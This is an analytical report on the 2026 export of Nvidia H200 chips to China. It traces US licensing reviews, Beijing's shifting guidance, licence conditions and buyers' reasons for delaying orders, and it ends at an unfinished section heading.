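The case against buying the H200 was prominent in China's state media. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that much of the most authoritative Chinese commentary treated dependence on the United States as the main danger. Chinese companies had built systems around the H20 before Washington cut off the supply. *Economic Daily* argued in December that temporarily loosening export controls could not repair the distrust caused by erratic US policy, and that companies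 would still worry about their next delivery.

Other objections would have applied even if Washington had been reliable. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied building any. Commentators also worried that the longer Chinese developers kept writing for Nvidia's CUDA, the harder it would be to move to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. And Chinese chipmakers needed sales to pay for research and to learn from customers using their chips at scale.

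The worry about lost sales was weakest in the short run. If Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon could sell every chip they made in 2026, H200 imports would not reduce their sales that year. The risk would grow as Chinese production caught up. Cambricon alone planned to more than triple its output in 2026, and by the time those chips were plentiful, customers would have spent another year writing software for Nvidia. State newspapers are a poor guide to what buyers thought, because companies that wanted the H200 had reason to keep quiet about it. Zhang expected them to buy a lot "in a low key manner".

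Officials considered ways to let internet companies train their models on H200s while guaranteeing customers for Huawei and Cambricon. One proposal from the December meetings would require every H200 purchase to include a set ratio of Chinese chips. Another would cap a company's Nvidia purchases relative to the domestic chips it had bought or planned to buy. A required ratio would cost a company little if it already planned to buy that many Chinese chips. But until officials announced the ratio, nobody could work out the full price of an H200 order.

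### Pause, customs block and stopped production

RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* cites a report by The Information, based on two sources, that Beijing asked some technology companies in the week of 5 January to halt their H200 orders. Beijing reportedly wanted to stop them stockpiling American chips before it had decided on the conditions, and was expected to make them buy domestic chips. Quartz pointed out that The Information did not name the companies or say how widely the request applied. One of Reuters' sources on the payment terms also described a temporary pause, and said regulators were still working out how many Chinese chips each customer would have to buy.

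On 8 January Bloomberg reported that China planned to approve some H200 imports within the quarter, for selected commercial uses. The military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies would not get the chip, though officials would consider individual applications from them. It was unclear how these limits would apply to cloud companies such as Alibaba, which rent computing power to state firms and government agencies. Bloomberg's sources could not say how broadly Beijing would define critical infrastructure.

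The messages so far were consistent, and a company could reasonably have concluded that it should wait a few weeks for the rules and then buy. Officials took a much harder line the following week. On Tuesday 13 January they summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary, and that week customs authorities told customs agents that the chip was not permitted to enter China. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now" in Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

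Officials gave no reasons, did not define "necessary" and did not say whether the ban was permanent. The Information reported that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered orders that companies had already placed. If they did, buyers who had agreed to non-cancellable terms could have lost money.

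BIS released its licensing rule in Washington on the same date. Beijing is 13 hours ahead, so a meeting there during working hours on Tuesday would have ended before the working day began in Washington. Chinese officials were probably not reacting to the rule's text, although they knew a rule was coming. Reuters listed several possible motives: protecting Chinese chipmakers with an outright ban, gaining time to settle the restrictions, or gaining leverage in talks with Washington.

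On 16 January the Financial Times reported that makers of H200 parts, including the printed circuit board, had paused production after the customs block. They had been working around the clock for deliveries planned for as early as March. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments*, 2026). If it was right, lifting the block would not restore the old delivery dates, because the suppliers would first have to restart production.

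### The first approvals

By 23 January, ten days after the meetings, Beijing had changed course again. Bloomberg reported that day that regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare orders and discuss quantities (*China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*, carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The regulators would encourage the companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition of final approval, but had not set a number.

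By 28 January ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy a combined 400,000-plus H200s, according to Reuters' *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. That was about a fifth of the reported orders. At $27,000 each, 400,000 chips would cost $10.8 billion. Other companies were waiting for later approvals without knowing the criteria. Two days later, Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* added the AI developer DeepSeek to the list. The industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, but the conditions were not yet final, and one source said the NDRC was deciding them.

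MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported instead that Beijing had already fixed the main condition, at 70 parts Nvidia to 30 parts domestic. If the ratio counts chips, buyers of 400,000 H200s would have to buy about 171,000 Chinese chips. The two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output that CNAS used average 500,000 chips, so this was feasible. Buying all 2 million H200s would require about 857,000 Chinese chips, well above that average, so the ratio would also have limited imports. Sources told both Reuters and Bloomberg that the terms were still open, so a company deciding in late January could not safely have budgeted on 70:30.

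Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) presented the approvals as a sign of warmer relations before Trump's planned April visit. MERICS, a German research institute on China, saw them as rationing, with Beijing letting a few companies that build large models have the H200 while steering everyone else towards Huawei and Cambricon. Rationing explains more of January's events, including the talk of domestic quotas and the exclusion of state companies.

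It also doesn't fit well with either explanation of the H20 refusal. If Beijing had rejected the H20 only to get a better chip, as McGuire thought, it had little reason to stop the H200 at customs. If it mainly wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, as ITIF thought, 400,000 H200s was a large exception, with more computing power than CNAS expected Huawei to produce that year.

Huang called the Reuters report of approvals "fake news" and asked what the point of it was when Nvidia had received no purchase orders. The lack of orders does not disprove the report, because an approved company does not have to order. A fifth source had told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning them into purchase orders. That account is consistent with both Huang's statement about orders and the other four sources' statements about approvals.

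His other remarks in Taipei suggest that the American export licence was still pending, as well as Chinese permission. "The actual license for H200 is being finalised," he said in Business Recorder's *Nvidia's CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026), adding that he hoped "also the Chinese government" would allow the sales. According to the headline, China was finalising the licence, and Reuters understood him the same way. But the word "also" suggests that Huang meant the American licence first and Beijing's decision second.

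## February 2026: buyers wait for the licences

On 3 February the Financial Times reported that a national security review in Washington was still holding up H200 sales to China, nearly two months after Trump's announcement. The Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (Tanna and Mishra, 2026), Reuters' account of the story, reported that Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether Washington would grant the licences and on what conditions.

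The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither Nvidia nor the State Department responded to questions it sent outside business hours. People following a review in Washington would probably know more about the State Department's position than about Chinese companies' thinking, so the report's explanation of the buyers' behaviour is its weaker part.

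There is much stronger evidence that the buyers were not ordering. Huang had said five days earlier that Nvidia had no orders from Chinese customers. The reason is less certain. In January, one of Reuters' sources had blamed Beijing's restrictions for the lack of purchase orders, while the Financial Times' sources blamed Washington's. Both explanations could be right. Beijing's late January approvals were still conditional, so ByteDance or Alibaba would have had some reason to wait even if the US government had already issued every licence.

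### How one department can delay a licence

The State Department has no veto over an export licence, but it can take up a lot of time. A 1995 executive order, which the White House explained to Congress when President Clinton signed it, created both the 90-day limit on licence decisions and the right of State, Defense and Energy to review any application. The deadlines for each step in the Bureau of Industry and Security's procedures add up to exactly 90 days:

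| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Review board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

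If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) registered an application on 15 January, the day the H200 rule took effect, a determined opponent could keep it undecided until 15 April without missing a deadline. The limit does not cover the time the President then takes. Some steps are also less strict in practice. The BIS page *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as the average for the chair's decision, so some decisions take longer.

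Departments rarely appeal to the advisory committee. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, said in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that only about 1% of applications reached the Operating Committee and that departments appealed 5 to 10% of its decisions. By those figures, about 5 to 10 of every 10,000 applications reached the advisory committee.

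The State Department would also have struggled to win an appeal. The Operating Committee's chair is a Commerce Department civil servant who is supposed to be neutral. On the advisory committee, Commerce, Defense, Energy and State each have a vote, and a tie leaves the chair's decision in place. State would therefore need the votes of two other departments to overturn an approval. If it lost there and at the review board, the Secretary of State would have to appeal to Trump, who had announced the sales himself.

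It was easier to ask for conditions. A former Commerce official described the usual process to Reuters, in the longer version of a story The Standard ran as *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. Commerce sends the proposed licence and its conditions to the other departments. Once they agree, it may send the conditions to the applicant and ask whether it accepts them. If the applicant suggests changes, the departments have to agree to those too. BIS can stop the 90-day clock during this exchange if the applicant accepts the delay. A department that insists on strict wording can therefore delay a licence for months, even while supporting it in principle.

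The H200 rule was also less than three weeks old. Kim recalled that new restrictions on Huawei and on military users in 2019 and 2020 led to many disputes before the committee, because the departments disagreed about what the policy was. The January rule did not define its standard for customer checks, so the departments could easily disagree again.

BIS tells an applicant its decision, but usually not which department raised which concern. Nvidia could at least see the conditions officials proposed to it. Chinese buyers were not the applicants, so they had to rely on what Nvidia told them or on newspapers.

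### Nvidia objects to the terms

The day after the Financial Times story, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, that the US government had said about two weeks earlier, around 21 January, that it was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s. But a person familiar with the matter said Nvidia had not accepted the conditions, including the customer checks "as now drafted". This person and two others said Nvidia was also negotiating over licences for other Chinese companies.

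The two reports seem to conflict, because the Financial Times said the government was still arguing and Reuters said it was ready to approve. Both could be true if the approval for ByteDance depended on conditions that the State Department had asked for or was still trying to tighten.

Nvidia disputed part of the Reuters account. It said that customer checks were important but "not the issue", and that the conditions had to be "commercially practical" or the market would move to foreign suppliers. It did not say which conditions were impractical. The most likely are the list of remote users and the limit on passing trained models to anyone the licence does not name, because these would interfere most with a cloud business. A cloud company gains and loses customers all the time, so a list drawn up for the application would soon be out of date.

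Nvidia also called itself an intermediary that could not accept or reject licence conditions on its own. This is partly right, because ByteDance would have to screen the users and guard the site, and Nvidia could not promise that without asking ByteDance. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, its procedures let it pause the review period while the applicant gets the foreign parties to agree to changes.

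But Nvidia would share responsibility for what the application says, because it signs it. Under BIS's procedures, a false or misleading statement in an application voids the licence from the day it was issued. If ByteDance misdescribed its customer checks and Nvidia passed the description on, chips Nvidia had already delivered could become unlicensed exports.

Nvidia had good reason to argue over exactly what it was promising about its customers, because the penalties are large enough to matter even to Nvidia. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to written testimony by David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). For a sale of 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the maximum would be $540 million. BIS had also recently fined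 Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent goods it had delivered from being transferred to blacklisted companies in the same country.

The government had its own reasons to be strict. Tang and Tran described renting computing power through the cloud as a "path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot get chips directly, and BIS had little capacity to catch violations later. Peters said his office's resources were "spread thin". The office had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 to police American exports of all sensitive technology, and the administration wanted to increase its funding by 123%.

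That is a reason to demand more before delivery, although stricter wording would probably deter companies that take their promises seriously more than those that don't.

### "Those terms Nvidia must live with"

On 10 February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a congressional hearing that the licence terms were "very detailed" and that his department had worked them out with the State Department. "Those terms Nvidia must live with," he said (Alper and Lawder, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*). If he was right, the two departments had largely settled their differences within a week of the Financial Times story, and the remaining dispute was between the government and Nvidia.

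Lutnick's answer dealt only with Nvidia, although its Chinese customers mattered too. Nvidia could accept a condition on remote users, but those customers would have to operate under it every day, and they could refuse it by not buying.

When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to keep to the restrictions, Lutnick deferred to Trump. He also said the "complex relationship" with China was in the hands of the President and the Secretary of State, and brought up China's use of rare earths and magnets as a weapon in trade disputes. In October 2025, before Trump allowed the H200 sales, he and Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce. Under it, Washington postponed for a year a rule that would have stopped shipments of American technology to thousands of Chinese firms. A buyer could reasonably conclude that its licence depended partly on how the truce was going, which better customer checks would not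 change.

The licence terms were still unsettled at the end of February. On 2 March, Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's comparable chip counting towards the limit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could then have bought at most 225,000 between them, although Beijing had reportedly approved more than 400,000. If one of them had placed a binding order for 200,000 chips in early February, its order would have been more than two and a half times the limit under discussion.

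### When it pays to order early

A simple calculation shows why a company would wait. Suppose it has to pay the full price when it orders and cannot get a refund. The Standard reported these terms in *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, but Nvidia denied them. Let P be the price of a chip, p the chance that Nvidia delivers it, and d the amount the company loses per chip by waiting for the licence and getting the chip later.

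If the chip arrives, a company that ordered at once is better off by d than one that waited. If it never arrives, the company that ordered has lost P and the one that waited has lost nothing. Ordering at once therefore pays, on average, only if:

p × d > (1 − p) × P

Dividing both sides by p gives:

d > P(1 − p)/p

The table applies this to the reported price of $27,000. For illustration, the last column assumes that a chip earns back its price evenly over three years, so each month of delay costs $750.

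| Chance of delivery (p) | Ordering at once pays if delay costs more than | Equivalent delay at $750 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $3,000 | 4 months |
| 0.75 | $9,000 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | $27,000 | 36 months |

The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody outside the two governments was well placed to estimate the real ones. But the cost of delay needed to justify an order rises quickly as delivery becomes less certain. A company in a hurry might well order with a 90% chance of delivery, but with a 50% chance, delay would have to cost it as much as the chip itself.

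Delivery also needed permission from both Washington and Beijing. If each had an 80% chance of approving and the two decisions were independent, the chance of getting both approvals would be 64%, and the required cost of delay would be about $15,200. They may not have been independent, because a successful meeting between Trump and Xi could have helped with both. If the two governments were certain to decide the same way, the chance would be 80% and the required cost would fall to $6,750.

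One of Reuters' sources expected at least some chips to reach China by the two presidents' planned April meeting, about two months away. At $750 a month, a two-month delay would have cost $1,500. Even with a 90% chance of delivery, the delay would have had to cost $3,000 to justify ordering right away.

Even $1,500 is probably too high, because an early order could not make the chips arrive before the licence. Ordering early also does not seem to have been necessary for getting a licence, since the government had reportedly agreed to approve ByteDance's purchase while Nvidia still had no Chinese orders. A company could let Nvidia's application go ahead, order on the day BIS approved it, and lose only the days or weeks that the paperwork took.

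The best argument for ordering early was scarcity. Chinese requests far exceeded both Nvidia's stock and the US cap, so a company that waited might get no chips at all. Going without them could cost a developer trying to keep up with its competitors' models far more than $750 a month. But an early order did not reserve a share of the cap, and it helped only if Nvidia and BIS dealt with customers in the order they had signed.

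### If the money is refundable

If Nvidia refunded the full price when it could not deliver, the buyer would lose only the use of its money in the meantime, which is about $340 per chip at 5% interest for three months. With a 50% chance of delivery, the cost of delay needed to justify ordering would then fall from $27,000 to about $340. With a non-refundable deposit of 10%, it would be $2,700.

Nvidia said customers paid nothing for chips they had not received. If that was true and the companies were worried only about non-delivery, even a small loss from waiting should have led them to order at once. They did not order, so either the payment terms were stricter than Nvidia said or the companies had other worries.

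One such worry was that the licences would carry conditions that made the chips less useful. Suppose an H200 is worth well over $27,000 to a cloud company under a mild licence, but only $20,000 under a strict one, because the company cannot rent it to some of its customers. If the licence is strict, a company with a binding order must still pay $27,000 for the chip and loses $7,000, while a company that waited can read the licence and decide not to buy. If mild and strict terms are equally likely, ordering at once pays only if delay costs more than $7,000 per chip. A refund for non-delivery would not help, because Nvidia would have delivered the chip. The buyer would need the right to cancel, which Nvidia's denial had not covered.

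This makes it more plausible that, as the Financial Times reported, customers were waiting to learn both whether the licences would be granted and on what conditions. Trump publicly favoured the sales, so some form of licence was fairly likely, but Nvidia and the government were still fighting over the conditions.

Waiting made sense for each company but left the buyers as a group worse off. Without firm orders, Nvidia had less reason to pay for new production, and its parts suppliers had reportedly stopped work in January. Once the existing stock was gone, later buyers would face a longer wait. No single company could prevent this by ordering early, and any that tried would have taken on the risk for the others.

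### "None approved" or "none sold"?

On 24 February Peters appeared at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing that was mainly about smuggling. The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, opened by citing a Reuters report from the night before that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). DeepSeek was one of the four companies with Beijing's conditional approval to buy H200s. When BIS reviews an application, it considers each party's reliability and any intelligence about that party, so the allegation could have hurt DeepSeek's chances of a licence.

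Peters's written testimony did not mention the H200. The subject came up when Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked how many H200s the government had approved for sale to China. News organisations reported the answer differently:

- Reuters' *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026) quoted Peters as saying "My understanding is that none so far" and reported that Nvidia had sold none.
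- The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026) had him saying "so far none have been sold".
- Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) used "sold" in its headline but gave the question as being about approvals.
- Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* concluded that the Commerce Department had not approved any sales.

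A sale needed both US government approval and a willing buyer. If the US government had approved no chips by late February, its review was enough to explain why Nvidia had sold none. If it had approved some and Nvidia had still sold none, either the licence conditions or the Chinese government was also holding up sales.

Nvidia published its annual results the next day and disclosed that it had a licence. According to its annual report, the licence was granted in February and covered "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers in China. The company had earned no revenue from the H200 licensing programme and did not know whether China would allow any imports. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported the disclosure that evening.

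The claim that no H200s had been sold therefore agrees with Nvidia's accounts. The claim that none had been approved was wrong by 25 February and may already have been wrong when Peters spoke. The government could have issued the licence in the day between the hearing and the annual report, but it is at least as likely that Peters did not know about it or was answering a question about sales. He was in charge of enforcement, while a different assistant secretary oversaw export administration, and he had qualified his answer as his "understanding".

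The confusion lasted for months. In May, Senator Chris Coons wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the government had licensed any H200s for export to China and whether Nvidia had shipped any (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026).

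## March to June 2026: Washington grants licences and Beijing withholds approval

Most of the American obstacle disappeared in the three weeks after Nvidia disclosed its first H200 licence. On 17 March, Jensen Huang told reporters in San Jose that Nvidia had been "licensed for many customers in China" and had purchase orders from many of them, according to Axios. The South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported him saying that things were completely different from two weeks earlier. Nvidia was also restarting production of H200s for China. Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) noted that the Financial Times had reported a halt to that production only weeks before.

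Five weeks later, the US Commerce Secretary told senators that Beijing would not let Chinese companies buy the chips, and by mid-May Nvidia had still not delivered any.

### How Washington settled its side

Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025, more than three weeks before BIS released its rule, to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). This is an automated news report on licensing records that a congressional committee published in November. If BIS registered the application the same day, the 90-day limit ran out on 19 March, two days after Huang spoke. Nvidia's annual report dates the first licence to February, so BIS probably issued many of the others between late February and mid-March.

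Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. That pressure may have contributed to the approvals.

The State Department did not stop the sales, but it seems to have got tougher conditions. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had said in February that his department and State worked out the terms together. Neither department said publicly which conditions State had asked for. Tang and Tran listed limits on resale, re-export and remote access among the licence conditions. These limits address the concern about how China could use the chips, which the Financial Times attributed to State. The licences also included the limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, which officials were still discussing on 2 March. It is unclear whether officials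 softened the customer checks that Nvidia had objected to or Nvidia accepted them.

### Orders placed and then abandoned

The Financial Times reported in February, citing sources, that Chinese companies were waiting to see the American licences. The March orders are the best available test of that report, and they are consistent with it. Nvidia had no orders in late January, when it had no licence, and many by mid-March, when it had many licences.

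But Beijing may have acted at about the same time. Financial News noted that some foreign media, citing sources, reported on 17 March that the Chinese government had approved purchases. Huang said that day that Nvidia had the approvals it needed from both governments, according to a letter that Senator Chris Coons's office published in May. If Beijing settled its conditions in March, that could also explain why companies began to order.

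Chinese companies that had placed purchase orders later told Nvidia that they could not complete them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. The American licences were still in place, but Beijing had changed its guidance.

| Date | US licences | Beijing's position | Purchase orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | None | Conditional approval for a few companies | None |
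| Mid-March | Many customers licensed | Approval reported | Many, by Huang's account |
| Mid-May | About ten companies licensed | Guidance against buying | Companies had withdrawn |

Companies ordered only when both governments appeared to have agreed. Orders changed between January and March, which suggests that the American licence mattered, as long as Beijing's position did not change much in between. The February report was therefore probably right about what companies were waiting for. But the change from March to May shows that an American licence could not produce lasting orders on its own.

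Huang did not say how many chips the March orders covered or how firmly they bound the buyers. By August 2026, exporters had to submit a purchase order or equivalent contract with any licence application for advanced AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security let buyers make the order contingent on approval. If this requirement already applied in the spring, some of the March orders may have been contingent. A contingent order protects the buyer if Washington refuses the licence, so it would have been a much smaller commitment than the prepaid orders reported in January.

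The requirement makes Nvidia's December application harder to explain. Nvidia asked to supply Tencent on 19 December, but Huang said on 29 January that he had no Chinese orders. Either the requirement came in later, or Nvidia submitted some kind of agreement that Huang did not count as an order.

Nvidia's payment terms are disputed, but the withdrawals also suggest that, at least by March, they were more lenient than full payment with no right to cancel. Under terms that strict, companies that backed out would have lost billions of dollars, and the press would probably have reported it.

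### Lutnick blames Beijing

On 22 April Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Beijing had not yet allowed the purchases because it wanted investment to go to Chinese chipmakers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* reported him saying that, as he understood it, Chinese cloud companies wanted to buy.

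Coons's letter of 5 May contrasted Lutnick's account with Huang's from March, but both men could have been right when they spoke. Chinese companies could have placed orders and then found that their government would not let the chips in. Five weeks was ample time for Beijing to change its position, as it had done within ten days in January.

Lutnick had an obvious reason to blame China, because his department had spent months defending a policy that had not yet led to any chip sales. A Reuters report in The Standard said sources blamed disagreements over the terms in both countries.

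### What ten companies could buy

On 14 May, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Aaj News carried the story as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Tom's Hardware also listed the online retailer JD.com. Each company could buy up to 75,000 chips, either directly from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Lenovo confirmed that it was an approved distributor. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips by then.

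Six months later, on 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put the total at more than 879,000 approved chips, much higher than the earlier figure. J News Network gave the exact number as 879,868, across 21 applications, from a BIS summary dated 11 May.

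The figure in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) counts chips that BIS had approved for export, not chips sold, and includes AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", which is consistent with the report three days later of no deliveries. The records cover December to May, but BIS did not necessarily approve any exports in December, when Nvidia was only starting to apply.

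EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed some of the approvals by buyer:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
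| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Total listed | 272,000 | 300,000 |

These approvals total 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for buyers that EconoTimes did not name, presumably including JD.com. Even if all 308,000 were H200s, Nvidia's share would be about 580,000. Ten full allowances would have totalled 750,000, but Baidu and BYD received less than the maximum.

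The limit was also looser than the one officials had discussed in early March, which would have counted AMD's chips towards a company's 75,000. ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD, so the limit must have applied separately to each manufacturer or to each subsidiary.

For Nvidia chips alone, the US licences were still restrictive. BIS licensed 225,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, although Beijing had reportedly approved more than 400,000 for the same three companies in January. The licences for Tencent covered about a sixth of what Nvidia had requested for it.

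The AMD approvals are surprisingly large. The Center for a New American Security had estimated that the January rule's limit on total sales would allow AMD to send only the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s, but BIS approved around 300,000 AMD chips for the listed buyers alone. The think tank may have badly underestimated AMD's American sales, or BIS may have licensed more chips than AMD could ship at the time, since the limit applies to chips shipped, not licensed.

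The Defense Department lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies, but this evidently did not disqualify them. The committee also objected that Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply Chinese buyers. J News Network reported that the committee based this objection on public reports raising questions about three firms, which is weaker than evidence that any of them had smuggled chips.

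### Requests for 3.4 million chips

Companies had asked BIS for permission to export 3,444,160 chips over the same period, nearly four times the number approved. At the H200's reported price of $27,000, those chips would cost about $93 billion, nearly twice Huang's estimate of China's AI chip market.

Chinese companies were unlikely to spend that much on two older American chip models. As with the 2 million "orders" reported in December, they or their suppliers may have asked for more than they needed, and some requests may count the same demand twice, since a company could buy from Nvidia or a distributor.

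A report on the summit published by the Senate Banking Committee called the deal a sell-out of national security and put the H200 sales at up to $26 billion. But BIS had approved at most 580,000 H200s by 11 May, and that many would have cost $15.7 billion, before any tariff that Nvidia passed on.

### The summit in Beijing

Huang was not on the original list for Trump's trip, but Trump later invited him and picked him up in Alaska on the way, which raised hopes of an agreement on the H200. On 14 May Huang told the state broadcaster CCTV that he hoped the two presidents would build on their good relationship.

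Flying home on 15 May, Trump told reporters that the chip had come up and that "something could happen". He said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own". Moneywise's *Trump's 25% cut on every Nvidia chip sold to China just backfired* also quotes him as saying, in the same remarks, that "China needs it". Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the same day that any movement was now up to China.

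Trump and Greer had the same reason as Lutnick to blame Beijing, but in this case other evidence supports their account. One Reuters source said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and another said pressure was growing there to block the orders or vet them strictly. China's industry ministry and its state planner did not answer Reuters' questions.

After the summit, Nvidia reported results for the quarter that ended in April and still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the following three months.

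### Why Beijing refused

The American explanation, that China wanted to protect its own chipmakers, matches what Chinese state media had argued in December. It also fits ITIF's view of the H20 refusal better than the January approvals did. Chris McGuire's view that Beijing rejected the H20 to get a better chip is harder to apply here, because the H200 was the better chip. Beijing could still have been holding out for Blackwell, but Trump mentioned no such request in the remarks reported after the summit.

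Security was another motive. The State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued two regulations on supply-chain security, and officials across the government were looking for foreign dependencies in critical technology, according to Reuters' source. Officials in Beijing also worried about tampering or hidden vulnerabilities because the chips passed through the United States, where a laboratory had access to every batch. China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the H20.

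The source who described Beijing's guidance said that changes on the American side had partly caused the shift, but it was unclear which changes. The limit of 75,000 chips is one possibility. Beijing had approved a larger quantity in January, and a smaller one would do less to relieve the shortage of computing power while still leaving companies dependent on Nvidia's software. This is a guess, and Beijing might equally have objected to the conditions on remote users.

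Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, wrote in *Export Controls*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the Chinese government used informal guidance to limit imports and encourage companies to buy domestic chips. Beijing therefore did not need to issue a formal ban. Such guidance has no expiry date, and companies that receive it have no published decision to appeal.

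### Use only in China, or only abroad?

Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that the American licences allowed companies to use the chips only inside China, while Chinese regulators told them to use any H200s only in their operations overseas. If this is right, no company could use a licensed H200 without violating either the licence or the regulators' instructions.

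Blockport is a weak source, and it dates the licences to December 2025, two months before the first licence listed in Nvidia's annual report. The longer Reuters story of 14 May described conditions on both sides in some detail but did not mention this conflict.

The part about American rules is still plausible, because BIS's January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. The licences also restricted re-export, so a company that moved its H200s from Shanghai to Singapore would probably have needed a new licence, which BIS was likely to refuse.

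The evidence that Beijing steered the chips elsewhere comes from August, when *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in Tom's Hardware that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The article does not show that regulators had given this instruction by May. It also put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, compared with 75,000 in the May records.

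It therefore remains unconfirmed that the two governments' instructions conflicted in the spring, and any conflict may have been less absolute than Blockport suggested. Hong Kong is outside the mainland for Chinese customs, but US export rules treat it as part of China, so a company could in principle keep its H200s there without breaking either government's instructions.

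## July to December 2026: small deliveries, stock in Hong Kong and Nvidia's halt

Very few licensed H200s had reached China by mid-July. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Kessler gave no figure in public, but he said the Commerce Department had sent Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

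BIS was still issuing licences. On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get approval for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. Deliveries stayed close to zero even as more buyers got licences, so the American review could no longer explain the delay.

### Ten thousand chips each

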